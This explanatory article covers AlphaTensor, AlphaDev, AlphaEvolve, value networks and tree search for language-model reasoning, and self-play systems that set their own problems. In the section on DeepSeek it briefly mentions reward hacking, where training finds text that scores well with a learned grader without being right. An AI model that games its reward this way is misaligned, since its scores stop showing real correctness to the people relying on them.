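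## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: algorithm discovery as a single-player game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaDev apply AlphaZero's method to single-player games. Each finished game produces an algorithm, and shorter or faster algorithms score higher. Both programs found previously unknown algorithms, so their work is closer to research than playing Go or poker is.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

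A matrix is a table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each of the four entries of the product C separately. For example, c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁. Each entry takes two multiplications, for eight in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, list his products:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
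- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then sums and differences of these:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

In c₂₁, the two a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel and leave the right answer. Strassen's method saves multiplications by using products such as m₄ in more than one entry. It needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, but the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. Applied twice, the method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

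Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications. The best known method uses 23, and mathematicians have proved only that it takes at least 19.

### How TensorGame works

The matrix problem can be restated in terms of a tensor, which in the 2×2 case is a 4×4×4 block of numbers. Its three dimensions correspond to the entries of A, B and C. It has a 1 wherever the product of an entry of A and an entry of B contributes to an entry of C, and 0 everywhere else, so it contains eight 1s.

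*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) makes this tensor the starting position of a game. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts a rank-one tensor, a block whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. The list u determines which entries of A to add together, v does the same for B, and w determines where the product of the two sums goes in C. Each move is therefore one multiplication. If the tensor reaches zero after R moves, the subtracted blocks add up to the original tensor, so the moves form a correct algorithm with R multiplications.

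The school method removes one 1 per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's first product, m₁, subtracts a block with eight non-zero entries. Two of them cancel 1s in the tensor, and the other six turn zeros into −1s. The tensor then has twelve non-zero entries instead of eight, but Strassen's six remaining products finish the game. A player who judged positions by the number of non-zero entries left would reject Strassen's first move.

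The player loses one point per move, so the school method scores −8 and Strassen's −7. A player who reaches the move limit with a non-zero tensor gets an extra penalty. Ideally, this would be the number of moves still needed, but calculating that is as hard as the original problem. The team instead used an upper bound that is easy to compute, the sum of the ranks of the tensor's matrix slices. The bound is crude. In the 2×2 case it is 8 for the starting tensor, whose four slices have rank 2 each. Strassen's first move raises two of the slices to rank 3, so the bound goes up to 10, although six more moves are enough.

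### Learning to play without an opponent

A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves, while TensorGame, the game AlphaTensor plays, has more than 10¹² in most interesting cases. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* compares it to a Rubik's Cube, which has 18. AlphaTensor's policy network can't score every possible move in TensorGame, so it proposes a sample, and the tree search considers only those moves.

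The value network predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. During search, AlphaTensor uses the mean of roughly the best quarter of that range. Suppose one position always takes 10 more moves to finish, while another takes 8 in a quarter of games and 12 in the rest. The first has the better average (10 against 11), but AlphaTensor scores the second higher. The game involves no chance and the program can replay it many times, so only its best game matters. A laboratory that can tolerate many failures might also want to judge projects by their best plausible outcomes, but it would then be more likely to pick ideas that its value network overrates.

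Fawzi and colleagues also needed examples of good play. It is very hard to break a tensor into few rank-one pieces, but trivial to make a tensor by adding up random ones. They made 5 million tensors this way, each with a known solution, and trained the network both to reproduce those solutions and to play the real game. Doing both worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random tensors don't have the same properties as the matrix multiplication tensors.

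AlphaTensor's other main technique was a change of basis. Writing the same multiplication in different coordinates gives a different tensor that needs the same number of moves, and any solution can be translated back into the original coordinates. AlphaTensor typically played about 100,000 of these versions at once and needed to solve only one.

### What AlphaTensor found, and how quickly others improved on it

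After about a week of training, AlphaTensor had matched or beaten the best known method for every size up to 5×5. Its most famous algorithm multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it didn't get below 49, although it found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms that use 49.

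People could also learn from AlphaTensor's solutions. For one special type of matrix, the team noticed a pattern in the solutions for small sizes, extended it to all sizes and proved that the resulting method works. This method uses about half as many multiplications as the previous best.

Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, so the team also tried adding measured running time to the final reward. ActuIA, an AI news site, reports that the resulting algorithms ran 10–20% faster than commonly used ones on the same chips. The new algorithms used as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, but suited the hardware better. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on another. Communications of the ACM described AlphaTensor's results as more theoretical than practical at that point.

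AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. This record lasted little more than a week, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022). Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 without machine learning in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂^{5×5} is still not the end of the story*.

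Their method makes small changes to an algorithm that already works. If two of its products share a factor, they can apply the identity

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c).

This "flip" gives a different correct algorithm with the same number of multiplications. After many random flips, some products may become similar enough to merge, which removes one multiplication. A computer can make 100 million flips within minutes.

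| Matrices and arithmetic | Best before 2022 | AlphaTensor | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5, modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5, ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5, ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, random flips starting from the school method got down only to 97 multiplications. Starting from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme, they reached 95 within seconds, so AlphaTensor's result helped in this case. For the other sizes in the table, Kauers and Moosbauer started from the school method.

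The difference in representation probably explains much of their success. A position in TensorGame isn't an algorithm until the last move, so the program has to estimate how promising it is. Every step of a random walk by flips is a working algorithm with a known number of multiplications, and the walk can continue without any estimate. But most flips don't lead to an algorithm with fewer multiplications, and Kauers and Moosbauer ask whether there is a systematic way to find the ones that do. A learned value function might help with that. Researchers are also still developing conventional search, as in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026).

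### AlphaDev and the sorting routines

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing short programs into a similar game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program, and each move adds one low-level processor instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two. The state consists of the instructions so far and the contents of memory after running them on test inputs. The reward depends on whether the outputs are correct and on how short or fast the program is.

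AlphaDev makes two value predictions, one for correctness and one for running time, which worked substantially better than a single prediction. Measuring running time reliably is slow because it takes many runs on several machines. During search, AlphaDev used the predicted time and measured the actual time for less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. This is close to what a laboratory would want from a value network, since predictions replaced most of the slow measurements and the remaining measurements kept the predictions accurate.

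| Task | Instructions, human version | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved when AlphaDev optimised for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort exactly 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort exactly 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Sort up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

One of AlphaDev's discoveries removes an instruction from the standard program for sorting three numbers. That program includes a step that finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so comparing A and B is enough. The team then proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The proof took more than three days, and they considered this method infeasible for four or more numbers.

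The new routines are now part of a standard C++ library that programs call trillions of times a day, by the team's estimate. They improved speed by up to 70% for sequences of five numbers, but by only about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000, where the short sorts are a small part of the work.

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a conventional search that makes random changes to a program, giving the search at least as much computing time. Starting from nothing, the random search failed to find the best programs. Starting from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length sorts and used less computation. On the variable-length sorts, AlphaDev's programs were faster, and in the worst case AlphaDev examined 12 million programs, while the random search examined 31 trillion.

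The learned value function therefore helped most when there was no good program to start from, or when a program's length was a poor guide to its speed. The random search had to use length as a proxy for speed, because timing every change would have taken too long. It might have done better with a running-time predictor like AlphaDev's.

Soon after the paper appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that the language model GPT-4 could find the same shortcut for three numbers. He had given it the existing code to improve, which is much easier than writing the program from scratch.

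### AlphaEvolve replaces the value network

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also starts from an existing program, and it has no learned value network. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of complete programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the new versions, and the best go back into the population.

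AlphaEvolve can do without a value network partly because it scores only complete programs, and partly because its language model has already learned a lot about which changes to a program are sensible. But a program's current score doesn't show how good its descendants could become. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve selects programs by balancing their scores against diversity, for example in length or complexity. This makes it somewhat less likely to discard a mediocre program that would have led to a very good one.

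AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. The AlphaEvolve paper, as quoted in the programming forum discussion *New 4x4 algorithm found*, notes that other methods already used fewer than 49, but nobody could apply them recursively to larger matrices. The approach doesn't seem to depend on DeepMind's resources, since the open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

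### Systems that learn during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't learn from the programs it tries, but several systems in 2026 reintroduced learning. TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), keeps training a language model on the one problem it is trying to solve, with a reward such as the speed of the program it writes. The model only needs to get better at that problem. The paper reports new best results on almost every problem tried, using an open model.

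This takes many attempts. *HarnessTTT* (2026) reports 25,600 per problem, in 50 rounds of 512. That many is manageable when each attempt is a program that runs in seconds, but impossible for most laboratory experiments.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) separates strategy from execution. It trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes, while a much larger frozen model writes the complete solutions. The small model's role resembles tactical research taste, although the model learns from the score on a single problem.

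*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) trains its system to make the choice that tree search makes in AlphaZero. The system decides both which earlier attempt to build on and which hypothesis to test next, whereas earlier work used a fixed rule for the first decision. Rewarding each step for its immediate result worked better than rewarding longer sequences, because it was clearer which choice had led to the result. But an experiment that is useful only because it makes later progress possible would get little immediate reward.

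### What people had to do first

TensorGame and AlphaDev's game have three of the four features: fixed rules, simulation that takes little compute, and unambiguous outcomes. Neither has an opponent to keep results informative, but a graded score partly makes up for this, because a player who finishes in 50 moves instead of 51 gets a better result. The random tensors and changes of basis added variety.

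The exact check also makes errors in the value network much less dangerous. KataGo lost games because it overrated its position. If AlphaTensor overrates a tensor, it wastes time or misses a better algorithm, but it can't end up with a wrong one. This protection depends on how complete the check is. The team tested AlphaDev's data-decoding programs on 80 inputs that covered common uses, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a tensor that reaches zero.

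People had done much of the research before either program started. They knew that faster multiplication and sorting would be useful, and mathematicians had worked out how to express matrix multiplication as a tensor. For AlphaTensor, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the numbers a move could use, typically to whole numbers from −2 to 2. They acknowledge that this could exclude efficient algorithms. DeepMind (2022) also credits a network designed for the problem and a way to exploit the problem's symmetries. For AlphaDev, the team wrote rules that removed illegal or redundant moves.

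Many problems don't have this form. Computational Complexity (2022), a blog on theoretical computer science, pointed out that most new algorithms come from new approaches, not just from the kind of decomposition AlphaTensor searches for.

AlphaEvolve accepts a wider range of problems, but its users still have to describe the goal and supply a starting program and a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only when they saw what AlphaEvolve produced.

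## Value models and tree search in language-model reasoning

AlphaEvolve scores only complete programs, but a language model that drops a hopeless approach to a mathematics problem early, as Sutskever described, has to evaluate unfinished work. Mathematics problems with known answers also have all four features except an opponent. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tried to combine language models with AlphaZero's search and value network, but the results have been much more mixed than in games.

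### States, moves and outcomes in a written solution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to treat this as a game. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each move adds one token to the end of that text. The policy is the language model. The reward is 0 until the model stops, when a program compares its final answer with the correct one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

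Many systems treat a whole sentence or step of the solution as one move. This makes the tree much shallower, but there are far more possible sentences than tokens, so the search can cover only a sample of them.

The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model writing it will reach the right answer from there. A process reward model instead grades individual steps. If the model writes a true equation that doesn't help, a grader that checks correctness will approve the step, but the value won't change. If the model makes a mistake that it usually corrects later, the grader will reject the step, but the value may fall only from 0.8 to 0.7. In practice the two overlap, because many process reward models learn from estimates of how often a step leads to a correct answer.

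Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in solutions to competition problems hardly change the chance of success. In one of their examples, a single step contains the key insight, and the model always reaches the correct answer after it. A good value function would identify such steps.

### Tree search with a learned value function

Early systems such as Tree of Thoughts had a language model rate its own partial solutions. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, trained a value function instead. They had LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, generate solutions to training problems, then trained a second copy of the model to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer would be right.

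The learned value function was more reliable than ratings from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. In Game24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. The same search solved 64.8% of these puzzles with the learned value function and 21.0% with GPT-3.5's ratings.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether search was worth its cost. A search writes many steps that it doesn't use, so they compared it with a model that spent a similar number of tokens on several independent solutions. A grader trained on finished solutions then helped choose the answer. (For chess endgames, the best attempt counted.)

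| Task | One attempt | AlphaZero-style search | Several independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 41.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Game24 | 12.7% | 63.3% | 50.6% |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 48.8% | 99.4% | 83.2% |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% | 96.9% | 73.8% |

Search was clearly better on the puzzles, logic problems and endgames, but had no advantage on ordinary word problems. Feng and colleagues think it had no advantage there mainly because independent attempts could use any sentence, while the search could choose from at most six at each step.

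They also tried one round of AlphaZero's training loop. After the model was trained to imitate successful solutions from the search, its accuracy without search on word problems rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. But a much simpler method, which samples 100 solutions per problem and trains the model on the ones with correct answers, reached 47.5%.

This simpler method is a basic form of expert iteration. The "expert" is the model with its failures removed, so it takes little work to build, but the model learns nothing from problems that none of its attempts solve. The method also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It is still useful on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a stage in DeepSeek-R1's training that used about 800,000 examples, which combined the best solutions from an intermediate version of the model with other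 material.

### rStar-Math and four rounds of improvement

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, was the strongest early case for the full AlphaZero recipe. The team trained a policy model and a second model to judge its steps, each with 7 billion parameters, on 747,000 problems with known answers.

The policy writes each step in words and as Python code, and the search discards any step whose code won't run. In most rounds, the search makes 16 passes through each problem. A step gains a point whenever a solution containing it reaches the right answer and loses a point whenever one doesn't.

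Guan and colleagues found these totals too noisy to use as exact scores, since it is hard to say which of several correct steps is best. But the totals could reliably separate good steps from bad ones. The team therefore trained the judge on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, one that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋),

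where r₊ and r₋ are the judge's scores for the better and worse step, and σ turns their difference into a probability. The judge has to get the order right, but the exact scores don't matter.

Each round trained the policy on the two best successful solutions to each problem, then used the new policy and judge to search for solutions again. The table gives scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

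| Round | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, policy alone | AIME, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

After the first round, most of the improvement with search came from the judge. When Guan and colleagues combined the first round's policy with the fourth round's judge, the system scored 87.0% on MATH, only 2.4 points less than with the final policy. The judge, which was trained to evaluate unfinished solutions, also did better than a model that graded only finished ones, which scored 82.6%.

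Search also produced better training data than simple sampling. A model trained on solutions found by search scored 78.4% on MATH, compared with 73.4% for one trained on the best of 32 sampled solutions.

AlphaZero learned from scratch, but rStar-Math's first round used solutions produced by a 236-billion-parameter model that already scored 75.3% on MATH. The system also depended on the answers supplied with the problems, some of which were wrong. About 10% of the problems were still unsolved after four rounds, and of the 20 that the team checked, 19 had an incorrect answer in the dataset.

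### Why DeepSeek dropped the value network

DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the same month as rStar-Math, but its team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had tried process rewards and tree search early in the project and given up on both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned grader also risks reward hacking, in which training finds text that scores well without being right, much as the attacker found positions that KataGo overrated. The value model meant to guide the tree search was too hard to train, so the search couldn't keep improving the language model.

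The standard training method at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also used a value network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the team replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A value network is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the final reward from partial text that the model may later revise, which is the difficulty Patel raised with Sutskever.

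GRPO compares whole solutions instead. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, a program checks their answers, and each solution gets the score

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r is its reward. If four of the 16 are right, each correct solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A brilliant step in a failed solution therefore counts against itself, and the model needs many samples for such errors to average out.

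GRPO worked very well despite being crude. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. That is much higher than rStar-Math's best result of 53.3%, but DeepSeek started from a far larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

DeepSeek's direct comparison of PPO and GRPO is more informative, though it used a fairly small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. The important setting was λ, which determines how much PPO relies on the value network's predictions about later text. At the usual value of 0.95, the weight of the final result falls by 5% per token. For a token 100 tokens before the end, that weight is only about 0.006, so the feedback comes almost entirely from the value network. PPO worked best at λ = 1, where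 it relies least on the network's intermediate predictions. The result then keeps its full weight, and the network supplies only a baseline to compare it with.

### Going back to rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested such predictions directly. They used carefully tuned PPO to train models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. The value network was barely better than random choice at comparing alternative next steps.

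VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with rollouts. A program can return to any point in a solution by giving the model the text up to that point and having it write several continuations. The share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. If two of ten continuations succeed from just before a step and eight of ten succeed from just after it, the step gets a credit of +0.6. VinePPO outperformed standard PPO and GRPO, and it reached their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though each round of training usually took longer.

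VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts, the reverse of the change AlphaGo's designers eventually made. Accurate values evidently help language models learn, so the difficulty was in training a network to predict them. One likely reason, which also applied to AlphaGo's first value network, is that every partial text in a solution is labelled with the same final result, so even a long solution supplies only one independent result.

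That may also explain why rStar-Math's judge did so much better. It learned from steps that the search had tested in several solutions, and it mostly compared alternatives that followed the same text. rStar-Math's solutions also consisted of distinct steps with working code, whereas DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens of free text, and later 65,536.

Like AlphaGo Zero's search, VinePPO and rStar-Math both need to return to the same point and try again, which research rarely allows.

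### The return of value models

Researchers returned to value models within months of DeepSeek's paper. *VAPO* (2025) describes a version of PPO for long reasoning and reports that it was the first method with a value model to significantly outperform methods without one. Like DeepSeek's paper, *VAPO* describes value networks as difficult to train for long solutions. They tend to have systematic errors, and training is unstable because the network learns partly from its own predictions. But *VAPO* argues that a better value model raises the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

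This is one team's result on problems with checkable answers. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) uses theoretical arguments to question how accurate VAPO's value estimates are and how well the method would work on unfamiliar problems.

A value model would also have a practical advantage over GRPO, which has to finish a whole group of attempts before it can score any of them, so one slow attempt holds up the rest. A value model supplies a baseline for a single attempt, so training could continue as each one finishes. This matters more as tasks get longer, and a laboratory would rarely run the same project 16 times to compare the results. A value model could also act as a "generative critic", writing out its reasoning before giving an estimate. This might make its judgments more accurate but would take more computation.

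Researchers also still use tree search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) covers systems that restrict the search to sensible steps and others that use search to label steps automatically for training a grader. Mathematics remains a popular test subject because its answers are easy to check.

### Why visit counts mean little in language

Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlphaGo's search doesn't suit language models because it depends on returning to the same move many times, and a language model will almost never write the same next thought twice.

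Suppose the model writes 16 possible next steps, all worded differently. Each has one visit, so its average value comes from a single evaluation. Every step also has the same visit share, 1/16, so training the model to copy these shares would not teach it which step was best. Two steps may express the same idea, but the search would treat them as unrelated.

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling a fixed set of steps at each point and restricting the search to that set. The search can then visit each step repeatedly, but it can't find a good step outside the set. In Game24, increasing the maximum set size from 6 steps to 50 raised the accuracy of one search method from 43.8% to 80.7%. Game24 has few sensible moves, so 50 samples may cover most of them, but an open-ended problem could need far more.

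Jang also worries that AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves would be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

Patel thought the main difference between Go and ordinary reasoning was that a short search in Go almost certainly improves on the network's first choice. In ordinary reasoning, he suggested, there is no way to improve the next step without solving the whole problem. Jang replied that "no way" was too strong. Mathematics has enough logical structure for a solver to back up and see which paths look promising, while a business negotiation has less. He said tree search for language models was still an open question and that some form of forward search might return.

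The rStar-Math results support Jang's qualification, since the system's judge improved the choice of steps. But the judge learned from hundreds of thousands of similar problems with known answers, and a researcher working on a new question has no such collection to train a judge on.

### How little a failed attempt teaches

Patel also compared how much a model can learn from being shown an answer with how much it can learn from trying to find one. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits of information, or about 10 bits when p = 1/1,000.

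A pass-or-fail attempt at the same odds provides far less on average:

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

A success provides the full 10 bits, but each of the 999 failures provides almost nothing. About 870 attempts would provide as much information as one labelled answer. Long tasks make this worse because each attempt uses more computation. If a program has to do two days' work before it gets a result, even an informative result takes a lot of computation.

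The comparison has limits. Bits measure how unexpected an answer is, and some of that information may concern the answer's wording. More importantly, nobody can supply a labelled answer to an open research problem, so a laboratory may have to learn from attempts, however inefficient that is.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens to 98.4% of groups of 16. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mostly avoided this because its base model had already learned a lot from text. The base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning, and a pass-or-fail result at that rate provides about 0.62 bits of information.

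A value function can extract more information from each attempt by identifying where the attempt went wrong. But it too needs successes in its training data, because if every attempt fails, it will learn to predict failure everywhere. Training on easier problems could help if what makes an attempt promising is similar on easy and hard problems.

### Searching within the text

Language models may not need a separate search program. Patel suggested that they already learn to do something like tree search in the text they generate, when they try an approach, abandon it when it isn't working and try another. Jang agreed that a model's output can look like human reasoning without an explicit tree.

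DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to go back and reconsider its steps without examples of this behaviour in its reinforcement learning. As training continued, its solutions became longer, it checked its work and explored alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so going back presumably helped the model get more answers right. The later R1 model is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek also trained it on examples written in a conversational, humanlike style and warns against reading too much into that style.

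A model that decides when to abandon an approach must have some internal estimate of how well the approach is working. That estimate would be a kind of value function, even though nobody trained it separately. But a model that can abandon a failing approach to a math problem won't necessarily do the same in research, as Jang found with the Claude models in his Go project.

The reward may be part of the reason, because a correct answer usually earns 1 whether the model finds it immediately or after a long detour, as long as it stays within the length limit. If a model recovers from nearly every wrong turn, the value of its partial solution barely falls when it makes one, so an accurate value function would give it little reason to turn back early. A wrong turn in research can waste months, so a value function for research would have to count the time and money spent as well as the final result.

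## Replacing the opponent: systems that set their own problems

In Go, self-play keeps the task at the right difficulty, and the rules determine who won. A language model that solves problems without an opponent needs another source of suitably difficult tasks and trustworthy answers.

One option is to keep the opponent and have language models play real games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the model on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, without training it on any such questions.

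| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |

Training against a fixed opponent worked badly because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Self-play also needed a correction for unequal roles. Moving first in tic-tac-toe, for example, is an advantage, so the team compared each result with the running average for that game and role. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

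These results give some support to Jang's idea of training automated researchers on Go and hoping that the skill carries over. But a model that had already learned to follow instructions improved by only 2 points, so ordinary training might also have produced part of the larger gain. The benchmarks also measure how well a model solves problems that other people chose, which is only part of research.

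### A proposer in place of an opponent

The alternative is to replace the opponent with a proposer, a model that sets tasks for a solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea, called asymmetric self-play, to Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), who had one copy of an agent do something in a simulated world and another copy undo or repeat it. The task had to be possible because the first copy had just done it.

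POET, a 2019 program from Uber's AI laboratory, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers. It kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tried each walker on the others' courses. This allowed some walkers to learn to cross difficult courses on which direct training had failed.

In 2025, several teams applied the idea to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes puzzles about short computer programs. The model that sets the problems in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes mathematics questions, and the one in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) writes questions based on documents. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SSR, in which a model plants bugs in working software and then repairs them.

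In all four, the solver attempts each task several times, and the proposer's reward depends on the share of attempts that succeed, p. R-Zero uses

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

so a task solved half the time earns 1 and one solved 90% of the time earns 0.2. (R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.) SPICE's reward also peaks at one half, but falls off along a smooth curve. Absolute Zero pays 1 − p, which favours harder tasks, and pays nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. SSR uses 1 − 1.8p, with a penalty of 0.8 at either extreme.

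| Share of attempts that succeed | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.04 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.80 |

Huang and colleagues use an earlier result to justify aiming for a success rate of one half. If p is the solver's success rate, the distance between its current policy and the best one has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. Because this is only a lower bound, a solver might still have more to learn from a task it solves one time in ten than from one it solves half the time.

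The experiments don't settle which formula is best. When Liu and colleagues tried different rewards in SPICE, their own led to an average score of 44.9%, R-Zero's to 43.6% and Absolute Zero's to 40.7%. But when Wei and colleagues tried rewarding any valid bug, regardless of the solver's results, that reward did almost as well as their formula. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. With eight attempts per task, as in SPICE, the standard error of p is about 0.18 for a task with a true success rate of one half.

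### Where the right answer comes from

Each task in Absolute Zero involves a program, an input and an output. The solver is given two of them and has to work out the third. If the program is missing, the solver is given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. The system runs the program in Python to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to compute it. The system also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

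Zhao and colleagues started with one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. But on Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, while training on human-written mathematics problems added 4.5.

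R-Zero has no outside source of answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which may be wrong. The p in R-Zero's reward is therefore the share of answers that match the label. The system keeps a question for training only if three to seven of the ten answers match. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%.

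SPICE takes its answers from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question, and the solver answers it without seeing the passage. Early in training, the proposer read a passage about the solar system and asked, "What is the diameter of the Moon?" Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses, which the solver could answer only by comparing ratios of sizes and distances.

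However, SPICE accepts any question in the right format, so the proposer could pair a correct number from a document with a question that the number doesn't answer. The documents still helped in one comparison, where the model reached 43.9% with them and 40.7% without them.

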